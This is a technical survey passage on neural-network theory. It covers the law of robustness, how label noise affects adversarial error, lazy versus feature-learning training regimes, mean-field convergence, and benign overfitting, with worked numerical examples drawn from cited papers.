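Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law of robustness. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size if the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. The proof uses the same geometry as the argument that λ0 is positive. At a typical point on a neuron's switching plane, all the other neurons are locally linear, so they cannot cancel the change in slope there. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L, which limits each neuron's contribution however large its weights are.

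Even without isoperimetry, a network that fits noisy labels must have steep slopes, because neighbouring inputs in a bounded region of d dimensions are at most about n^(−1/d) apart and noise gives many of them different labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for any bounded input distribution, according to the summary in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026). Adding parameters cannot lower this bound, because it doesn't depend on p. For n = 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072.

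### The scale of CIFAR-10

An uncropped CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸ for the 50,000 training images. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had about 1.5 million parameters (p), a hundredth of nd, so √(nd/p) is about 10.

Including the omitted constants removes this guarantee. If each weight has 32 bits, the network can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so ln N is at most about 22p. With c = 1, which is about right for the unit sphere, the bound from the counting argument falls to 1.1. Random points on that sphere are about 1.4 apart, so fitting two points with opposite labels already requires a slope of 1.4. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite classes has an even weaker constant, 1/100 instead of ½, because it also covers approximate fits.

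Photographs also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST they use a value between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. In experiments they cite, the accuracy of robustly trained networks on adversarially perturbed MNIST images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

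Their prediction for ImageNet is much less certain. They assume an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of input coordinates and conclude that robust models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, more than any network then trained for the purpose. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With that estimate, the required number of parameters, nd, would be only about 6 × 10⁸, which existing networks had already reached.

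### Mislabelled neighbours

A more direct argument counts how many new inputs lie close to a mislabelled example. Sanyal and colleagues assume that k balls of radius r/2 together contain a share c₁ of the data. Each ball has a probability of at least c₂/k and contains inputs of only one true class. Every training label is wrong with probability ν, independently of the others. If

n ≥ (k/(νc₂)) · ln(k/δ),

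then with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at radius r. With this many examples, every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled one, and any other input in the ball is within r of it. For example, with 100 equally likely balls that cover all the data and 1% wrong labels, 76,000 examples make every input vulnerable with 95% probability.

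To test this, Sanyal and colleagues took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1 and made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted every label. With pixel noise of variance 1, test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, while adversarial error rose sharply. The adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples in the network's last hidden layer, which is consistent with the theorem. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster with label noise than test error did.

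They also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked versions of the images. After they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. But 9,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, so the network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

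Adversarial training also fails to fit some rare, correctly labeled examples. On CIFAR-10, training a residual network against weak attacks lowered its accuracy on unmodified test images from 95.25% to 92.77%, and training against stronger attacks lowered it to 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues stress that removing label noise would not be enough to make networks robust, because standard training also produces decision boundaries that are too simple.

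*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the assumptions about the balls. Suppose a bounded region contains a share μ of the data, and covering it takes N balls of radius r/2. If n is at least (8N/(μν)) · ln(2N/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least μ/4.

For attacks that change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, although the effect appears in experiments with 50,000. No theorem about all interpolating classifiers can lower the requirement to that level without further assumptions. On the unit sphere, Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier that fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples with an adversarial error that goes to zero as the dimension d grows. For d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10¹³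 examples. The classifier's output changes only near isolated training points, which new inputs almost never approach. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on which interpolating function training produces, or on special structure in the data.

The type of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained residual networks to fit labels assigned by human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. Networks that fitted uniformly random label errors at the same rates had higher adversarial error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Human errors fell more often on unusual images, which have few neighbours.

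### What lazy training finds

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study the particular function that training selects. They measure its sensitivity at a new input as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient with respect to that input. A robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows.

Their first model has random features, so training changes only the output weights. Suppose the labels contain noise, the width is much larger than n and d, and n is much smaller than d^1.5, up to logarithms. For smooth activation functions whose average slope under a Gaussian is not zero, such as tanh, the sensitivity is then at least of order n^(1/6). This bound holds at any such width, whereas the one from the law of robustness falls to zero as the width grows. The proof gives a stronger bound, of order d/√n, which weakens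 with more data.

Their second model is the linear approximation of a two-layer network with a trained hidden layer, as in the NTK theorems. It has k neurons, and its activation function is even, meaning that it gives z and −z the same value. If k is at least of order n and at most of order d, the sensitivity is at most of order

log k · √(nd/p).

This matches the law apart from the logarithm, so here overparameterisation is enough for robustness.

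The linear part of the kernel explains the difference. For random inputs in high dimensions, the Gram matrix is approximately μ₁²C + μ⋆²I, as in the Rules-and-Facts model. If n is much smaller than d, C is close to the identity, and kernel regression fits random signs partly with a linear function whose slope is about √n · μ₁²/(μ₁² + μ⋆²). Extra width does not reduce this slope. For the ReLU kernel H∞, μ₁ equals μ⋆, so fitting 1,000 random labels produces a slope of about 16 at nearly every input. An even activation makes μ₁ zero, which removes the linear part.

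In experiments on synthetic data, the sensitivity of the NTK model kept falling with width for the even activation z², but levelled off about ten times higher for tanh. Bombari and colleagues also found a gap between the two activations on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the model with the even activation gives x and −x the same output, so it cannot learn a linear rule. Its guarantee of bounded sensitivity also requires the number of training examples n to be at most of order the input dimension d, whereas CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as input coordinates.

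In a fixed dimension, fitting noise makes lazily trained networks sensitive to small changes in the input. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolant diverges, while early stopping achieves the best possible rate. The proof relies on the infinite-width limit. In simulations from *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), the adversarial risk of one interpolating method rose from 1.233 to 2.246 as the sample grew from 80 to 300 examples, while that of a non-interpolating method fell from 0.191 to 0.121. Training a neural network for longer more than doubled its adversarial risk, from 1.313 to 3.042, but raised its ordinary prediction error only slightly.

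### Network size and robustness in practice

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's sensitivity, because multiplying all outputs by ten also multiplies the constant by ten but changes no predicted class. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted class. Its result covers a finite class of classifiers, with p the logarithm of the size of the class. If a classifier's training error is at least ε below the lowest true error in the class, this average distance is at most the larger of a constant times √(p/(nd))/ε and a term of order 1/√d. A small model that fits noise must therefore be sensitive to small changes at typical inputs as well as at its steepest point.

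They then trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, and widths from 128 to 2,048, to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average distance, which they estimated by attacking the networks, increased with width and then levelled off. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), however, found in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* that the Lipschitz constants they measured in deep networks rose and fell with the test error during double descent.

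Neither pattern shows that reaching nd parameters is enough. Von Berg and colleagues did not vary the amount of label noise, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of width. They also leave open whether gradient descent favours classifiers whose decision boundaries lie far from the data.

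## Training in which the kernel changes

The theorems on fitting arbitrary labels mostly describe lazy training, in which the kernel stays close to its initial value. In ordinary training, the kernel often changes substantially. Networks trained this way can also fit random labels, but a fixed kernel may poorly predict how fast they do so and their errors on new inputs.

### Laziness comes from scale

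Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that multiplying a network's output by a large number α makes it train lazily, as large width does. The output is then αh(w), where h is a smooth function of the weights w that equals zero at the starting weights w₀. The larger α is, the less the weights have to move to produce a given output, and the less the gradients change on the way.

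A model with one weight illustrates this. Let the output be αh(w), where h(w) = w² − 1, and start at w = 1 and train towards the label 1. Training ends where α(w² − 1) = 1, at w = √(1 + 1/α). With α = 1, the weight moves to 1.41 and the kernel, which is the squared slope of the output with respect to w, doubles. With α = 100, the weight moves to 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1%.

For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues summarise this in one number,

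κ = ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / (α‖Dh(w₀)‖²),

where Dh contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and D²h the second derivatives. Training is lazy if κ is far below 1. Because h(w₀) = 0, the first factor is just the size of the labels, and κ falls as 1/α. In the one-weight model κ is 1/(2α). For α = 1 that is 0.5, and the slope in fact changes by 41%.

They also proved a convergence theorem in which width does not appear. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of h's Gram matrix at the start, and suppose Dh changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. If

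**α > 32 · ‖y‖ · ‖Dh(w₀)‖ · L / λ^(3/2),**

gradient flow on the squared loss brings the error to zero exponentially fast. This holds for any labels, random ones included, as long as λ is positive. For the one-weight model and a label of 1 or −1, the theorem asks for α > 16, although any α above 1 is enough. It does not cover the ReLU.

Width matters because it usually changes the scale. If a factor c(m) multiplies the sum of the m neurons in a two-layer network, the expected κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·c(m)). Both terms vanish as m grows if c(m) = 1/√m, but the second stays constant if c(m) = 1/m, so in that case the network need not become lazy at any width. Larger starting weights also push a network towards laziness, because doubling every weight in a ReLU network with q layers and no biases multiplies the output by 2^q.

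The same architecture can therefore train lazily or not. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that any architecture behaves linearly in suitable limits. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the starting scale, learning rate and width determine whether very wide networks train lazily. The loss also matters. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) derives conditions under which wide networks stay lazy even with losses such as cross-entropy, which keep the outputs growing.

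### What lazy training costs

Chizat and colleagues then trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once with α = 10⁷. They gave each layer in both networks seven or eight times the usual number of channels. The accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
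| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |

The gap of about 30 points became a standard argument against explaining deep learning by a fixed kernel. But the lazy networks had not fitted the true training labels, because the small eigenvalues of their Gram matrices left training far from finished. The table therefore does not separate slow fitting from poor prediction. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% on the same task.

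Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by solving the kernel regression exactly instead of training a lazy network. They define the feature-learning gap as the kernel's test error minus the network's. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the two errors were similar up to about 10,000 training examples, beyond which the network's was lower. The gap is far larger on some synthetic tasks, such as learning "staircase" functions like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term builds on an earlier one. On these functions, the network's error was orders of magnitude below the kernel's with more than about 1,000 examples.

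Less lazy training is not always better, though. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied the output scale of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as training became less lazy. When they trained a linear classifier on the learned features to classify a different set of images, CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply at the least lazy settings.

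*Don't be lazy* (2025) tests ways of scaling each layer's contribution in transformer language models with L layers. A factor of 1/√L leaves the layers partly lazy, while 1/L does not. In models with 179 layers, the validation loss was 2.417 with 1/√L and 2.330 with 1/L. Relative to an earlier standard with no such factor, 1/L saved 34.4% of the training compute and 1/√L wasted 23.7%. Neither model is a kernel method, so these figures don't measure the full harm of laziness.

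### How far the kernel moves

In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the kernel changed during training. They trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell aeroplanes from frogs, using 2,048 CIFAR-10 images with their true labels. Their measure, rotation, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the starting and final Gram matrices, treated as vectors. Rotation generally increased with the ratio of layers to channels.

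At the smallest of three initialization scales, the kernel hardly varied between random initializations, but in networks with 256 channels its rotation during training grew tenfold with depth. A kernel that was predictable at initialization was therefore not always stable during training, which suggests that these should be separate conditions, as they are in the finite-width proofs.

In shallow, wide convolutional networks, the kernel rotated little but changed by about its own size, mostly by growing. This growth matters less to the theory than its size suggests, because multiplying the whole kernel by a constant leaves the predictions k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y unchanged and affects only the speed of fitting. Fully connected networks of comparable width came closest to the theory, and the shallow ones kept a nearly constant kernel at two of the three starting scales.

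The kernel also changes when a network fits noise. When Göring and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, a convolutional network's kernel changed about as much as it did with the true labels. So a large change in the kernel is not evidence that the network has learned anything useful about new inputs.

Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) make a more drastic claim about attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different parts of the input. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* puts the necessary width for CIFAR-10 above 10²⁹, but its argument does not support this. The attention step in the model has no trainable weights and mixes whole training examples with one another, so the model is Du and colleagues' two-layer ReLU network on transformed inputs. Du and colleagues' theorem applies whenever no two of those inputs are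 parallel. The 10²⁹ figure comes from an upper bound on the kernel's error, which can show that a width is enough but not that it is necessary. In the paper's experiments, the network stayed far from its kernel limit as width grew, but this is weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

Even when the kernel changes, the eigenvalues of K(t) determine which errors shrink fastest at each moment. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) applies this to diffusion models, which generate images after learning to predict the random noise added to training images. Because each image appears with many different noise patterns, the eigenvalues split into large ones, which correspond to general features of the data, and small ones, which are tied to individual images. The model therefore learns to produce new images long before it starts to reproduce its training set. Urfin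 and colleagues derived the split for lazy training, then found it in networks trained on photographs of faces well beyond the lazy regime. In those networks, a penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues also suppressed memorisation.

### Averaging the neurons

With a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m, a two-layer network's output is the average of its neurons' terms. Changing the output by 1 then requires a typical neuron to change its term by about 1, however many neurons there are. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, each would move by about 1 instead of 0.01, provided the learning rate is m times larger to make up for the smaller gradients, so the features and the kernel would both change during training.

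In the mean-field limit of infinite width, the distribution of the neurons' weights describes the network, and training moves this distribution. The output is linear in the distribution, so the squared loss is convex in it. This convexity does not guarantee that training succeeds, because gradient flow can shift existing neurons but cannot add new ones where they would help.

Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under certain conditions, training cannot settle on a distribution with more than the minimum loss. At any such distribution, adding more of some kind of neuron would lower the loss. If the starting distribution put at least a few neurons in every region of weight space, some of them are of roughly that kind. If training settled, the gradient would keep pushing their output weights in the same direction and those weights would grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that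 training had settled.

The growth argument relied on the shape of the activation function. It covered ReLU-like functions, for which doubling the input doubles the output, and, in networks with one output, bounded functions such as the sigmoid. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, May 2026) extended it to smooth variants of the ReLU such as GELU, to networks with several outputs, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads, each under further conditions.

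When a network can fit any labels on the training inputs, the minimum squared loss is zero, so these results also cover random labels. But they guarantee much less than the kernel theorems. They assume that the distribution converges, whereas Du and colleagues prove that the loss converges. They also give no rate, so they don't bound the training time, and they apply to networks with infinitely many neurons. Petit and colleagues prove that a large enough finite network stays close to the infinite one up to any fixed time, but as in Jacot and colleagues' original theorem, one has to fix the time before choosing the width.

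Convergence rates are known in special cases. Petit and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and co-authors that the squared training loss falls exponentially in wide networks with the 1/m factor and fixed output weights. The proof requires linearly independent inputs, so there can be no more training examples than input coordinates.

### Fitting pure noise while the features move

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, follow training all the way from learning to interpolation. Their network is

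f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

with weight vectors wᵢ of length 1. Gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers, except where they hold the output weights fixed. The inputs are Gaussian. They let n and d grow in proportion, then let m grow while holding

**r = n/(md)**

fixed. This is the number of training examples per hidden-layer weight, the ratio that also appeared in Benigni and Paquette's eigenvalue formula. All output weights start at the same value a₀. If a₀ does not depend on m, the network starts in the mean-field regime. If a₀ = γ√m, the factor in front of the sum becomes γ/√m and the start is lazy.

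They first take labels that are pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. A theorem of Bartlett's from 1996 limits how closely such a network can follow noise: the agreement is at most a constant times the average size of the output weights times √(d/n). To fit the labels, the average output weight must therefore be at least a constant times

τ√(n/d) = τ√(rm).

A network whose output weights stay small cannot fit noise, however many neurons it has.

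Montanari and Urbani predict a threshold γ*(r) for fitting when the output weights are held at γ√m and r is below 1. The threshold lies between 0 and 1 in units of τ. Training should reach zero loss when γ is above it and get stuck at a positive loss when γ is below it.

If training also updates the output weights, a network that starts below the threshold grows until it reaches the threshold. From a mean-field start, the network's output first shrinks almost to zero. By times of order √m, the hidden neurons have turned through large angles, but the training error has hardly changed. The output weights reach order √m only at times of order m, and the network then fits the noise. A network with a lazy start above the threshold fits the noise in a time of order 1. With the same data and width, the starting scale alone can change the time needed to fit random labels by a factor of order m.

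While the output weights slowly grow, the training error at any moment is close to what it would be if those weights were frozen at their current size and all the others were fully trained. Simulations of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent closely followed the predicted curves.

### Learning first, overfitting later

Next they add a signal to learn, so each label is φ(u · x) plus noise, where u is a hidden direction and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. From a mean-field start, training passes through three phases.

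At times of order 1, the neurons turn towards u, and training and test error fall together with a negligible gap between them. Between times of order 1 and order m, the training error declines slowly, the test error stays about level, and the output weights grow but remain far below √m. At times of order m, the output weights reach order √m, the training error goes to zero, and the neurons lose their alignment with u, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The test error rises to about that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

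One of their examples shows how much this increases the error. The function φ is the network's activation function. It has a variance of 1.07, of which a linear function of the input explains 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. At the end of the first phase, the mean squared error on new noisy labels approaches 0.09, which is the variance of the noise and the lowest possible value. Their formula for the end of training gives between 0.26 and 0.30. Most of the increase comes from the network losing the nonlinear part of φ that it had learned, and the rest comes from fitting noise.

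Since overfitting sets in at times of order m, larger networks start to overfit later if r stays the same. With a lazy start, the network skips the feature-learning phase partly or entirely, so it never reaches the low test error that occurs in the middle of training. Stopping early is clearly worthwhile in this model, unlike in the large image classifiers in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, which got little or no worse late in training.

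Only the beginning of this account has been proved. Montanari and Urbani prove that, for bounded activation functions and a mean-field initialization, the output weights grow at most linearly in time, so the gap between training and test error stays small at times well below m^(1/4). They also prove that the network follows the mean-field equations up to times of order (log m)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, for m = 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is 10 and (log m)^(1/3) is about 2, while the predicted overfitting happens at times around 10,000.

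The results on the threshold, the time of order m and the unlearning all rely on an approximation. Each training example is random, so the error on it is a random function of the weights. Montanari and Urbani replace this function with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance, derive equations for the simpler problem, and study them partly by solving them numerically. The agreement with simulations is good evidence that the results also hold for the original problem, but nobody has proved this.

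### Flipped labels and good predictions

A network trained outside the lazy regime can fit corrupted labels and still predict well on new inputs. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett proved this in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) for inputs in two clusters, centred at μ and −μ, with Gaussian-like scatter in d dimensions. The cluster determines the true label, and an adversary flips a small constant fraction of the n training labels. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer network with a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a smaller slope for negative values. The starting weights are so small that the first training step takes the network out of the lazy regime. If d is at least of order n², up to a logarithmic factor, and μ has a suitable length, the network fits every label, including the flipped ones, and its error on new inputs is close to the best possible.

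A linear classifier whose weight vector is Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels, shows why high dimension makes this possible. Let n = 100, d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖² = 40, with unit variance in each coordinate and 10 flipped labels. A mislabelled training input's own term contributes about 10,000 to its score in favour of the wrong label, and the other 99 examples contribute about 3,200 against it. The random remainder is about 1,100, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label. A new input has no term of its own, so the 3,200 in favour of its true class is opposed only by the random part. It is nearly three times as large as that part, and the classifier is wrong on about 0.2% of new inputs.

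The balance fails if d is too small, because an example's own term no longer outweighs the rest. It also fails if d is too large for the given μ and n, because the random part then outweighs the signal. Montanari and Urbani study a very different setting, with many more examples than input coordinates. Their inputs therefore cannot be nearly perpendicular to one another, and there are fewer directions in which the network can fit noise with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

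In Frei and colleagues' data, a linear rule is already optimal. Xu and co-authors (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied data on which no linear rule does better than chance. The data form four clusters, at μ₁ and −μ₁ with one label and at μ₂ and −μ₂ with the other, and a constant fraction of the labels is again wrong. After a single gradient step, their two-layer ReLU network fits every training label but predicts new ones almost at random. Many steps later it predicts nearly as well as possible while still fitting the wrong labels. The network therefore fits the noise before it learns the pattern, which is the reverse of the usual order.

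Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that a small convolutional network follows the usual order, fitting correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. Each input has one part that carries the true label and another that is pure noise. In the first stage, the network learns the informative part, which fits all the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. In the second, it uses the noise in the mislabelled examples to fit their wrong labels, and its predictions on new inputs get worse.

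The logistic loss helps to explain the switch. The size of each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is the output times the label. Suppose 90 examples have the correct label, 10 have the wrong one, and the network uses only the features they share. At an output of zero, every example contributes equally, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by nine to one. When the output reaches ln 9, or about 2.2, the factor is 0.1 for each correct label and 0.9 for each wrong one, so the two groups' contributions cancel. From then on, the network can lower the loss only by using what distinguishes individual examples. The mislabelled examples also have by far the highest losses at that point, which is why Han and colleagues' analysis supports the common practice of cleaning data during training by keeping the examples with small losses and setting the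 others aside.
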